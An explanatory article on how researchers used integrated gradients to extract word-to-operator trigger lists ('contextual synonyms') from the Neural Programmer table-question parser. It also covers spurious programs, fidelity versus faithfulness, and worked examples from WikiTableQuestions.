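# Extracting contextual synonyms and readable rules from a neural network for semantic parsing

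## What are contextual synonyms, and why extract them from a network?

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a program that a computer can run. The sentence is usually a question, and the program computes the answer from data such as a sales database or a table on a web page. Engineers can write the translation rules by hand or train a neural network on examples, but nobody can read the rules directly from a trained network. A network that answers such questions better than chance has presumably learned some link between a word like "most" and the operation of taking a maximum. Researchers have tried to extract this knowledge, as groups of words that act alike or as if-then rules, and to check whether the result accurately describes the network. The Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables, is convenient for this because its output is a short program made of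 named operations.

### From a question to a program

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) use as an example a table of five race results, ordered from the earliest year to the latest. Three of the table's columns are enough to follow the example.

| Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
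| Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
| China | 7th | 180.32 |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", and the answer is Thailand. A correct program keeps the rows whose Position is 1st (Finland and Thailand), takes the last one, and prints its Venue. The program's built-in steps are its operators, which could be named select, last and print. Pasupat and Liang write the program as a single nested formula in which "last" becomes "the row with the highest row number", but the computation is the same.

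The words in the question contribute to the answer in different ways. "1st" exactly matches a cell in the table. The parser has to link "where" to the Venue column, even though the question doesn't contain the word "venue". "Last" determines the operator, and if it were replaced with "first", the answer would be Finland.

A wrong program can also return Thailand. Thailand's row happens to have the largest Time in the table, so a program that takes the row with the maximum Time and prints its Venue gives the right answer for a reason unrelated to the question. Pasupat and Liang call such programs spurious and point out that changing the data in the table exposes them.

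### Word lists written by hand

The simplest way to connect words to operators is to keep a list. *Analyza* (Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues, 2017) describes a parser that does this, which Google used in a spreadsheet product and in a database for its sales force. One list holds "intent words" such as "top", "compare" and "list". Another holds names for the things in the data, where a column headed PRICE may also need the entries "cost", "charge", "amount" and "fare". The parser looks up each word of the question in these lists, and a hand-written grammar assembles the matches into a database query.

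Much the same team then adapted the parser to Wikipedia tables in *Abductive Matching in Question Answering* (Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues, 2017). There, "how many" signals a count, while "highest" and "most" signal an ordering, which for a question like "What was the highest attendance" amounts to calling max.

Such a list is attractive because anyone can see what went wrong when the parser makes a mistake. The parser either failed to match a word or matched it to the wrong thing, and a developer can look up which and fix the entry. Analyza showed users which words it had ignored by repeating their question with those words struck through.

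The list is never finished. The Analyza team went through its logs twice, looking for common words that the parser had failed to recognise. The first round raised precision (roughly, the share of questions that the parser interpreted correctly) from 75% to 81%, and the second raised it to 90%. The parser still ignored 2.7% of all words, or about one word in every six questions, since the average question had 6.3 words. The team stopped there because each remaining word was too rare to be worth the effort, and new ones would always turn up.

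Sometimes a word missing from the list is also a sign that the parser lacks an operation. In an earlier version of the parser for Wikipedia tables, "next" and "previous" repeatedly went unmatched. Adding them to the list would not have helped by itself, because the parser had no operation for picking a row by its position. The developers concluded that they needed to build one.

### Words that act alike

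Contextual synonyms are words that lead a network to the same operator in questions about tables, whether or not they are dictionary synonyms. The term comes from *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning* (Mudrakarta, 2019), a doctoral dissertation whose abstract treats the contextual synonyms learned by a model as rules. Mudrakarta tabulates synonyms for column names, such as "movie" for a column headed Title. The idea applies to operators with little change, and operators are easier to study because there are few of them and they stay the same from one table to the next.

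Contextual synonyms need only have the same effect in one setting, whereas dictionary synonyms share a meaning and are interchangeable in most sentences. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) lists "how", "many", "number" and "total" among the words that trigger count in the Neural Programmer. This is reasonable, because a question about the total number of events needs the same program as one about how many events there were. But "how many" can't replace "total" in "a total stranger", and in a question about a table of household bills, "total" most likely means a sum. Pasupat and Liang (2016) give "total" as an example of a word that corresponds to sum.

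The Neural Programmer could not have learned that second use of "total", as a sum, because count is the only aggregate operation listed in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016). Some apparent discoveries about language therefore result from the choice of operations, and might well disappear if the network had more of them.

The phrase "how many" is also an unreliable guide to the operation a question requires. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) includes two questions about a table of Olympic Games. "How many events were in Athens, Greece?" requires counting rows, and the answer is 2. "How many more participants were there in 1900 than in the first year?" requires subtracting 14 from 24. Both questions begin with "how many", so a list that assigns the phrase a single operation gets one of them wrong.

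The layout of a table can create synonyms too. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that the triggers for prev, the operator that moves to the preceding row, include "before", "previous" and "above". "Before" is usually about time and "above" about space, but in a table whose rows run from the earliest year to the latest, the row above holds the earlier year. If the newest year were at the top instead, the two words should correspond to different operators.

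### The questions and tables

The questions come from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset that Pasupat and Liang built for their 2015 paper. It has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, each with at least eight rows and five columns. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote each question in response to one of 36 prompts meant to encourage harder phrasing. One prompt asked for a question containing the word "first" or a synonym, which invited different words for the same operation. Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept only the roughly 69% for which at least two of these workers agreed on the answer.

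Pasupat and Liang set aside a fifth of the tables, together with all the questions about them, for testing. Every test table is therefore new to the parser, and many have columns that did not appear in training (the whole collection has 3,929 different column headers). This is also why they could not begin with a complete word list, since a list written in advance can't cover the columns of unseen tables. Operator words do carry over to new tables. For example, "last" means much the same thing in a table of ships as in a table of elections.

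The questions require a fair range of operators. In a sample of 200 that Pasupat and Liang sorted by hand, 13.5% needed only a table lookup and another 5.5% needed a step to a neighbouring row. Another 15% needed an aggregate such as count, and 24.5% needed a superlative such as "most" or "last". Their parser could not express another 21%.

The dataset gives the answer to each question but not the program that produces it. On the race table, the maximum-Time program and the correct program both return "Thailand", so the answer supports them equally. A parser trained this way can attach words to the wrong operators without being penalised, as long as its answers are right often enough.

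### Why extract them?

Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser, which was not a neural network, contained something like a word list after training. It generated many candidate programs for a question and ranked them by a weighted sum of features. Many of the features paired a phrase with a piece of program, such as "last" with argmax. When Pasupat and Liang removed these phrase-specific features, accuracy on their development data fell from 37.0% to 17.6%. They also tried adding a list by hand, so that count, for instance, could enter a program only if the question contained trigger words such as "how", "many" and "total". Accuracy barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.1%, which they took to suggest that the parser had already learned the connections.

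In a parser like that, each pairing has its own weight, so anyone can print the list. A neural network has no separate entry for "total" and count. It stores what it has learned about the word in numbers that it also uses for every other word, so someone has to infer the list from how the network responds. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced a method for this, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method divides a network's output among the parts of its input. They also gave two reasons for wanting the result.

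One reason to extract contextual synonyms from a network is to harvest rules that a developer can add to a rule-based system. The Analyza team found its missing words by combing through logs of users' past questions. A network trained on the 14,152 training questions of WikiTableQuestions has processed many different phrasings, so its list of synonyms might offer candidates that no one on the team had thought of.

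The other purpose is to understand and debug the network, and for this a wrong entry is more useful than a right one. Alongside "before", "previous" and "above", the list for prev contains "many", which doesn't belong there, as Mudrakarta and colleagues note. A developer harvesting rules deletes "many" to get a better parser. Someone who wants to know how the network behaves has to keep it, because the network does respond to "many" as a synonym for prev, and a cleaned list would hide that. I think it is easy to slip from one purpose into the other without noticing.

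### Four measures of success

Because extraction has two purposes, "the extraction worked" can mean several things. Four measures cover most of these meanings, and one question illustrates all four. Mudrakarta and colleagues looked at "which nation earned the most gold medals?", which the Neural Programmer answers correctly. Its program uses first, the operator that takes the top row, instead of max, and the answer is right only because the table lists the nations in order of rank. Suppose someone describes the network with the rule "most calls max".

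| Measure | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the answer right? | The network names the right nation. |
| Fidelity | On what share of inputs do the rules give the same output as the network? | The rule names the same nation as the network, so this question counts as a match. |
| Faithfulness | Does the description reflect how the network reaches its output? | No: the rule has max where the network used first. |
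| Readability | Can a person read and check the description? | Yes: "most calls max" takes a few seconds. |

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. The Neural Programmer that Mudrakarta and colleagues trained answers 33.5% of the validation questions correctly. Rules with perfect fidelity would have to reproduce its wrong answers to the other two thirds. Rules that answered more questions correctly would be a less faithful copy of the network, though someone building a parser would welcome the improvement.

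Making the rules readable can also reduce their fidelity to the network. A lookup table of the network's outputs for every question in the dataset has perfect fidelity on that dataset, but nobody would learn anything from reading it.

The gap between fidelity and faithfulness is the hardest to see because the faulty rule matches the network exactly on the medal table in its current order. If the rows are shuffled, the two will probably give different answers, since max still returns the nation with the most gold medals, while first returns whichever nation is now in the top row. A fidelity score therefore depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it, and a high score on tables that are all in rank order is weak evidence that the rules describe what the network does.

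## How does the Neural Programmer turn a question into a program?

The Neural Programmer is a neural network with a fixed set of table operations. For each question, it selects four operations in sequence and runs them on the table, and the fourth produces the answer. Its designers programmed the operations by hand, so training affects only which operation the network selects at each step and which column it applies the operation to.

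Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) introduced the design in *Neural Programmer* to avoid hand-written grammars, which developers often have to write separately for each subject area. They tested the network on artificial tables of random numbers, with questions generated from templates, and it answered about 99% of them correctly even when the tables had ten columns. They then allowed several wordings for each operation, in effect adding synonyms to the data. This reduced accuracy on five-column tables from 99.1% to 89.0%, the largest drop in any of their tests.

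A year later, *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* adapted the network to WikiTableQuestions, whose questions were written by people. Mudrakarta and colleagues analysed this second version.

### The parts of the network

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network first processes the question one word at a time, updating a list of 256 numbers after each word. The final list represents the whole question. Each word also has its own list of 256 numbers, a word vector, which starts out random and changes during training. The 2016 team found that starting from ready-made word vectors did not help. They suspected that such vectors place "maximum" and "minimum" close together, while this task needs them far apart.

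The network replaces every word that appears fewer than ten times in the training questions with a single "unknown" symbol. Pasupat and Liang counted 9,671 different words in those questions, and only about a tenth of them appear more than ten times, so the network has separate vectors for roughly a thousand words. This limits what anyone can extract from it, because the network can't distinguish the unusual phrasings that a developer is most likely to leave off a hand-written list.

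A second, simpler recurrent network records the operators and columns selected so far. Without this history, the Neural Programmer would make the same selection at every step, because the question doesn't change.

The selector combines the question and the history. At each step it gives every operator a probability, and it does the same for every column. Neelakantan and colleagues compute the operator probabilities as

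$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U \tanh(W[q; h_t])\big)$$

where $q$ is the question vector and $h_t$ is the history vector at step $t$. The matrix $W$ mixes the two, and tanh squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. $U$ has one row for each operator, so multiplying by it gives each operator a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The 2016 version also feeds in a weighted mix of the question's words, with weights that depend on the history, so that different words can matter at different steps.

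Training adjusts all these numbers together, so a link between "most" and max is spread over the word vector, the LSTM, $W$ and $U$.

The formula has no term for the table, but the table can still influence the choice of operator, either through markers that preprocessing adds to the question or through the names of columns selected at earlier steps, which enter the history. The first step has no history, so the first operator depends only on the question and its markers.

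### The fifteen operators

Most operators change the row selector, a list with a 1 for each table row that is currently selected and a 0 for each row that isn't. Every row starts out selected. The names below follow Mudrakarta and colleagues where they use a short form.

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| select | Selects rows whose entry in the chosen column matches a phrase in the question |
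| mfe | Selects rows with the most frequent entry in the chosen column |
| max, min | Keeps the selected row with the largest or smallest value in the chosen column |
| >, <, ≥ (geq), ≤ | Selects rows whose value in the chosen column passes a comparison with a number from the question |
| first, last | Keeps the top or bottom selected row |
| prev, next | Moves the selection up or down by one row |
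| reset | Selects all rows again |
| count | Returns the number of selected rows |
| print | Returns the selected rows' entries in the chosen column |

The 2015 version also had sum and difference operations, which are missing from the 2016 list. Without a difference operation, the 2016 network can't calculate how many more participants the 1900 Olympics had than the first Games, however well it processes the words.

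The operator names in the table can mislead, because an operator's effect depends on what comes before it. If every row is selected, prev moves the selection up by one row, which drops the bottom row. Mudrakarta and colleagues found this in the program for "which nation earned the most gold medals?", which is reset, prev, first, print. Here prev doesn't change the answer, because first takes the top row either way.

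A later operator can also erase the effect of an earlier one. By the formulas in the 2016 paper, select, mfe and the comparisons apply to the whole table and replace the current selection instead of narrowing it. For "who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil?" the network produced max(nation), select(nation), max(silver), print(nation). The first operation, max(nation), doesn't affect the result because select overwrites it. Anyone collecting the words that lead to max would still count this question as an example.

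### One program, step by step

Mudrakarta and colleagues give the example program "reset (score), reset (score), min (score), print (name)", which finds the person with the lowest score. The selector picks a column at every step, so reset appears with a column even though it ignores it. Here is the program applied to an invented table for the question "who had the lowest score?"

| Name | Score | Selected after steps 1 and 2 (reset, reset) | Selected after step 3 (min) |
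|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Lind | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Reyes | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Haas | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mori | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two resets change nothing, since all rows are already selected. They fill the spare steps, because the network always runs for exactly four steps and this question needs only two. At step 3, min subtracts 1 from each row's current number for every selected row with a lower score, stopping at 0. One person scored lower than Haas, so his number becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Two scored lower than Reyes, and 1 − 2 also becomes 0. Nobody scored lower than Mori, so he keeps his 1. At step 4, print returns the Name entry of the only row still selected, "Mori".

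The four-step limit also caps the length of a program, so a question that needs five operations is out of reach.

### Matches between the question and the table

To connect the question to a table the network has never encountered, preprocessing compares the two and adds a marker to the question when it finds a match. Mudrakarta and colleagues call the markers tm_token and cm_token. Judging by the names, the first marks a match with a table entry and the second a match with a column heading. The gold-medal question fits this reading, since "nation" and "gold" are headings and the question receives cm_token. The network treats the markers as words, so they can appear in a list of the words that influence it, even though no user typed them.

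The network also receives two column priors, tm and cm, which raise or lower the chance of selecting a column according to these matches. They matter when the question doesn't name the column. "What is the total number of runner-ups listed on the chart?" requires the Outcome column, but the word "outcome" isn't in the question, and it is so rare in training that the network converts it to the unknown symbol. The question matches the column because "runner-up" is an entry in it. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* reports that accuracy on the development questions, which were held out from training, falls from 34.1% to 31.1% without this kind of match information.

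### Soft selection in training, hard selection afterwards

When the network answers a new question, it selects the most probable operator and the most probable column at each step. This hard selection yields a program that a person can read.

Hard selection is a problem during training. Training computes how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would affect the error, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. With hard selection, a slight change usually leaves the same operator most probable, so the answer stays the same and the computation gives no direction for the adjustment. During training the network therefore uses soft selection, running all the operators and blending their results in proportion to their probabilities.

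Suppose that at step 3 of the score example the selector gives min a probability of 0.6, last 0.3 and first 0.1, and that the other steps are already right. Both min and last select Mori, and first selects Okafor. The blended row selector therefore holds 0.9 for Mori and 0.1 for Okafor, and the network gives the cell "Mori" a 0.9 probability of being the answer. Since "Mori" is correct, the main part of the error is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, which shrinks as that probability approaches 1.

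The 2016 team also tried hard selection during training, using REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples choices and makes the rewarded ones more likely, but the network failed to learn. Nine of the 15 operators use a column, so a table with five columns offers 51 different choices at each step and almost seven million programs in all. A network that starts by choosing at random will rarely find a program that earns a reward.

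### Why training on answers rewards spurious programs

Weak supervision, which means training on answers without the programs behind them, is much cheaper than paying experts to write a program for every question. But in the score example, it doesn't favour the program that matches the question. Training can reduce the error to zero by moving the remaining 0.1 from first to either min or last. The table runs from the highest score to the lowest, so "take the lowest score" and "take the bottom row" give the same answer.

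The form of the answers adds further ambiguity. If the answer is "2", the network can count two rows or print a cell that contains a 2. If the answer is a name that appears in several cells, any of them might be the right one to print. The 2016 team computed the error mainly for whichever option is closest to the right answer. This is sensible without more information, but it also tends to reinforce early lucky guesses.

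Some programs in the 2016 paper give the right answer only by luck. For "what team is listed previous to belgium?" the network selects the rows that match Belgium, moves up one row from each, takes the first resulting row and prints the team. This works only if Belgium appears once. If it appeared in rows 3 and 8, the program would return the team in row 2 and leave out the one in row 7.

### Altered tables

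Pasupat and Liang estimated how common spurious programs are and found a way to remove many of them. For each training question, they generated every program, up to a size limit, that gives the right answer on the original table, which produced about 25,000 programs per question on average. In the questions they annotated by hand, about 3,000 of these were different ways of writing the correct program, so the great majority were spurious. The Neural Programmer has fewer operations and would have fewer candidates, but it has the same problem.

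They then altered the tables by drawing new cells for each column at random from the existing ones, while keeping anything the question mentioned. In one altered version of the race table from the previous section, Germany and China have the first-place finishes, with China lower in the table, and Hungary has the largest Time. A correct program for "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" now returns China. The program that takes the maximum Time returns Hungary, so it is spurious.

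Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered tables per question and grouped the programs that gave the same answers on all of them, which left an average of 1,237 groups. Paying people to answer every question on 30 tables would have been expensive, so they calculated which five tables would best separate the groups. Crowd workers answered the question on those five, and Pasupat and Liang discarded every program whose answers differed from the workers'.

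This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs, but the figure comes from only 177 questions and excludes the cases where the method failed. In 11.3% of the questions the workers' answers eliminated every program, and in 9% they eliminated the correct ones. With perfect answers, the method would have removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. The remainder can still be large, since 7.9% of 20,000 spurious programs is almost 1,600.

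If a column is sorted in the original table, Pasupat and Liang keep it sorted in the altered ones. In a medal table sorted by gold, the top row would still have the most gold medals, so `first` would still give the same answer as `max(gold)`. Accuracy on the altered tables therefore probably understates how often a parser relies on row order. Even so, the Neural Programmer's accuracy on them is only 23%.

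Spurious programs also make a parser less accurate. In *It was the training data pruning too!*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a 2017 parser by Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner that learns from lists of candidate programs. The parser produced surprisingly few spurious programs, and they learned that its training lists had already been through Pasupat and Liang's filter. When they retrained it on unfiltered lists, its accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The Neural Programmer had no such filter because it doesn't train on lists of programs, so Mudrakarta and colleagues suggested adding the altered tables and their answers to its training data instead.

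### How accurate it was

In 2016 a single Neural Programmer answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.1% for the conventional parser that Pasupat and Liang had published a year earlier. Averaging the predictions of 15 networks raised the figure to 37.7%. Mudrakarta and colleagues' copy scored 33.5% on the development questions, close to the published 34.1%. Later parsers have beaten all of these results, but the Neural Programmer's were respectable for a network trained on about 11,000 examples. Networks without built-in operations did far worse on subsets of the same data. One that wrote out the answer word by word reached 8.9%, and one that pointed directly at table cells reached 4.0%.

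The 15 networks differed only in their random starting values, but they answered different questions correctly. At least one network was right on 50.5% of the development questions, while their averaged prediction was right on 37.5%. A list of synonyms extracted from one network might therefore differ somewhat from a list extracted from another.

### What the named operators make visible

A network that outputs only an answer gives researchers little to summarise. "Thailand" is the answer to one question about one table, and a rule that leads to "Thailand" is useless anywhere else. An operator such as max comes up in hundreds of questions about unrelated tables, so researchers can collect those questions and look for the words they share. Researchers also know what max computes, because a programmer defined it, so they can concentrate on when the network selects it.

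The programs are also short and repetitive. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* sorts the correctly answered development questions into eight patterns.

| Pattern (leaving out reset) | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| select, then first, last, prev, next, max or min, then print | 27.1% |
| select, count | 22.1% |
| select, print | 17.5% |
| max or min, then print | 13.5% |
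| first or last, then print | 9.5% |
| count | 6.5% |
| a comparison, then count | 2.1% |
| mfe, print | 1.7% |

Two thirds of the correct answers involve select, which matches the question against the table, so part of what the network does for those questions has little to do with synonyms for operators.

The program also helps a developer locate a mistake. In Mudrakarta and colleagues' conference slides, the network turns "Which country won the most medals?" into max(total), print(nation), which returns Cuba. When they changed "most medals" to "most number of medals", the program became max(bronze), print(nation), and the answer became Argentina. A developer who saw only the two answers would know that something had gone wrong but not where. The programs show that max was right both times and that the network switched to the wrong column, but not how the added words caused the switch,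 which happened inside the selector.

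## How are word-to-operator lists extracted from it?

Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to give each word in a question an attribution, a number for how much the word raised or lowered the probability of the operator that the network selected. They then collected the words with high attributions for each operator.

### Adding up gradients along a path

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. Training already computes gradients, so they are easy to obtain, but the size of a word's gradient is an unreliable measure of its importance because outputs level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only possible cause. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is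 zero because the function is flat there. Similarly, when a selector gives `first` a probability of 0.99, a slight change to any one word will hardly move the probability, so even the decisive words have gradients near zero.

Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline, an uninformative input such as an empty question. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and collects the gradients on the way. The attribution of input number $i$ is

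$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline and $F$ is the output to explain. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is the distance that input number $i$ travels. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, which averages 0.5. Since $x$ travels a distance of 2, its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole of the rise in the output.

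In the Neural Programmer, a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the 256 numbers in its vector.

The points along the path don't correspond to real questions. A list of numbers halfway between an empty slot and "most" doesn't represent any word in the network's vocabulary, so the method relies partly on how the network responds to inputs that never occurred in training. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their baseline for text, a list of zeros for every word, is not a valid input either. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a list of zeros is a natural stand-in for a word that doesn't matter. That is plausible, but it justifies the starting point better than the points in between.

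### From an integral to a sum

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 20$, the points in the example are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the nine points below 1 and 0 at the points above it. At exactly 1 the function has a corner, where software usually takes the gradient to be 0. The attribution is therefore 2 × 9/20 = 0.9, which is 10% too low. With 200 points, it is 0.99.

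Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total of the attributions with the change in the output, and to add steps if the two don't match. Mudrakarta and colleagues put the running time at under half a second per example.

### What the attributions guarantee

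That check is possible because of a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. If the probability of an operator is 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the real input, the attributions total 0.8, and each is a positive or negative share of that change. Economists had already used the same calculation, called Aumann-Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among the people who benefit from it.

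An input that has no effect on the output gets an attribution of zero. The odd entries in the trigger lists therefore reflect real dependencies in the network. For example, if "many" has a nonzero attribution for `prev`, then the probability of `prev` depends on "many" somewhere along the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. This is sensible if the aim is to credit inputs, but it means the attributions only show how the output responds to the words. They can't distinguish between internal mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

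Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by properties like these because experiments were hard to interpret. One common test alters the highest-scoring parts of an input and checks whether the output changes. A strange result may come from the network, the attribution method or the unnatural input, and they found no test that could separate the three.

These properties don't fully determine how credit is divided, though. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs rise from baselines of 0 to 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the path. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, averages over every possible order, and credits each input with 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call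 the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The division of credit within a phrase like "how many", where the network may need both words, therefore depends in part on the method.

The Neural Programmer already computes weights for the question's words when it blends them at each step. Reading those weights would be easier, but they leave out the influence a word has on the selector through the LSTM's summary of the whole question. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection to reading such weights in LSTM networks generally.

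### A first attempt: predicting the type of answer

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a simpler task from WikiTableQuestions before anyone applied it to the Neural Programmer. They trained a standard sentence classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the answer would be a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other text. Hand-written parsers do this with trigger phrases; for example, "when" at the start of a question indicates a date. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the classifier's predictions to the words in the question, using a list of zeros for each word as the baseline.

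Most of the attributions agreed with rules that people already use. For example, "how many" indicated a numeric answer, as in "how many townships have a population above 50?". The attributions also suggested a rule that Sundararajan and colleagues considered new, that a question containing "total number" calls for a numeric answer. They also exposed a mistake in the classifier, which treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?". The prediction was right, but a rule that classifies every question containing "charles" as yes/no would be useless.

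However, this was only a small demonstration. Sundararajan and colleagues print nine questions with their highlighted words and don't report how often "total number" or "charles" had this effect. The "total number" result was also not very surprising, because Pasupat and Liang had put "total" on their hand-written list of words for `count` two years earlier.

The type of an answer also doesn't determine most of the program, since a numeric answer can come from either `count` or `print`. The Neural Programmer has to select one of these operators, so its attributions can be more specific.

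### Which outputs, and compared with what?

Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions for the network's selections rather than its final answer, because training affects only the selections. The network selects an operator and a column at each step, so a four-step program contains eight selections. For each selection, $F$ is the probability of the selected operator or column.

The baseline is an empty question about the same table. Padding replaces every word, and zeros replace the two column priors, tm and cm. The column names stay unchanged to isolate the effect of the question.

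The network returns a program even when the question is empty, and this is the default program for that table. The operator probabilities for an empty question were heavily skewed, although Mudrakarta writes in *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning* that he expected each of the 15 operators to have a probability of about 0.07. When he also blanked out the column names, the probabilities were still skewed towards `reset`, `prev`, `max` and `print` for the four steps, at 0.41, 0.37, 0.50 and 0.97.

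So the baseline isn't neutral, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is close to zero. The attributions for the Neural Programmer therefore explain why a question led the network away from its default. If the selected operator is the same as the default, there is nothing to explain, so Mudrakarta and colleagues set its attributions to zero. They do the same for selections that can't affect the answer, such as the column that accompanies `first`.

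### The gold-medal question

For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the two programs compare as follows.

| Step | Empty question | Actual question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset (bronze) | reset (gold) |
| 2 | prev (bronze) | prev (gold) |
| 3 | max (total) | first (gold) |
| 4 | print (nation) | print (nation) |

The default program is nearly correct. It drops the bottom row, which holds the totals in many medal tables, and prints the nation with the most medals overall. To answer the question about gold medals, the network only had to change the column for `max`, but it changed the operator to `first` instead.

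This is the only selection that both differs from the default and affects the answer, so Mudrakarta and colleagues report nonzero attributions for it alone.

| Input | Attribution for `first` at step 3 |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| cm_token (marker for a column match) | −0.10 |
| tm (table-match prior) | 0.00 |
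| cm (column-match prior) | 1.96 |
| **Total** | **0.99** |

By completeness, the total is the change in the probability of `first` from an empty question to this one. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a rise of 0.99 means `first` went from almost impossible to almost certain.

The individual entries are harder to interpret. The 1.96 for cm can be larger than any probability because the negative entries cancel much of it. The −0.62 for "most" means that, over the whole path from the empty question to the real one, "most" lowered the probability of `first` on balance. Deleting "most" wouldn't raise the probability by 0.62, because it is already close to 1.

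The network is right to link "most" to `max`. Its link from "gold" to `first` is more questionable. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that "gold" is a trigger for `first`. In *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning*, Mudrakarta comments that this trigger may be robust in this dataset, but that a developer would be unlikely to write such a rule.

"Gold" is only part of the explanation. The attributions of the seven words and the marker sum to −0.97, so together they made `first` less likely. The column-match prior, with twice the attribution of "gold", outweighed them. The prior can influence an operator only through the columns selected at earlier steps, and here the column at steps 1 and 2 changed from bronze to gold. Neither `reset` nor `prev` uses its column, but the change did enter the history that the selector uses at step 3. The network also computes the prior from the words in the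 question, so deleting "gold" would remove both the word and its match with the gold column. The 0.98 attributed to "gold" therefore understates the word's contribution.

The dissertation prints the same matrix with slightly smaller values: 0.85 for "gold", −0.53 for "most", −0.36 for "nation", 1.69 for cm and zero everywhere else. These add up to 1.65, but a probability can't rise by more than 1, so the dissertation presumably leaves out the smaller contributions. The pattern is the same, but the completeness check only works on the full column.

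### From single questions to lists

"Gold" has a high attribution here but is not on the published list of triggers for `first`. A high score on one question is not enough to identify a trigger, because it can come from a peculiarity of that question's table.

Another question in *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning*, "which composer is listed below pete doherty?", has a more regular trigger. "Below" has the highest attribution among the words for three of the four operators: 0.21 for `select`, 0.45 for `next` and 0.39 for `last`. It makes sense as a word for `next`, and it appears on the published list for that operator but not on the lists for `select` or `last`.

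Building the lists requires one cut-off for how high a word's attribution must be and another for how many questions it must reach that level in. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't state either cut-off in the paper or its supplement, so a reader can't tell whether "peak", the last word on the list for `first`, is there because of dozens of questions or a handful.

Mudrakarta's dissertation gives more detail about a related set of lists, which link groups of words to whole programs. To make these lists, he used only questions that the network had answered correctly, took the three words with the highest total attribution in each question, and discarded any group of three that occurred only once. He chose the number three by hand. The same cut-offs may not apply to the operator lists, but they give an idea of how much judgement goes into such a summary.

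### The lists

The supplement to the 2018 paper has lists for 12 of the 15 operators, nine of which are below. Mudrakarta and colleagues point out that several triggers are irrelevant to their operators, and the last column contains the examples they name in the text.

| Operator | Triggers | Named as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| count | many, how, number, total, of, difference, between, long, times | – |
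| max | most, largest | – |
| min | least, the, not | not |
| mfe | most, cm_token, same | same |
| first | tm_token, first, before, after, who, previous, or, peak | – |
| last | last, or, after, tm_token, next, the, chart, not | not |
| prev | before, many, than, previous, above, how, at, most | many |
| next | after, not, many, next, same, tm_token, how, below | not, same |
| geq (≥) | at, more, least, had, over, number, than, many | – |

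A person would write many of the same word-operator pairs. "Largest" leads to `max` and "least" to `min`. "Most" appears for both `max` and `mfe`, and both are right, because "which nation won the most medals" needs the largest value in a column and "which nation appears most" needs the most frequent entry.

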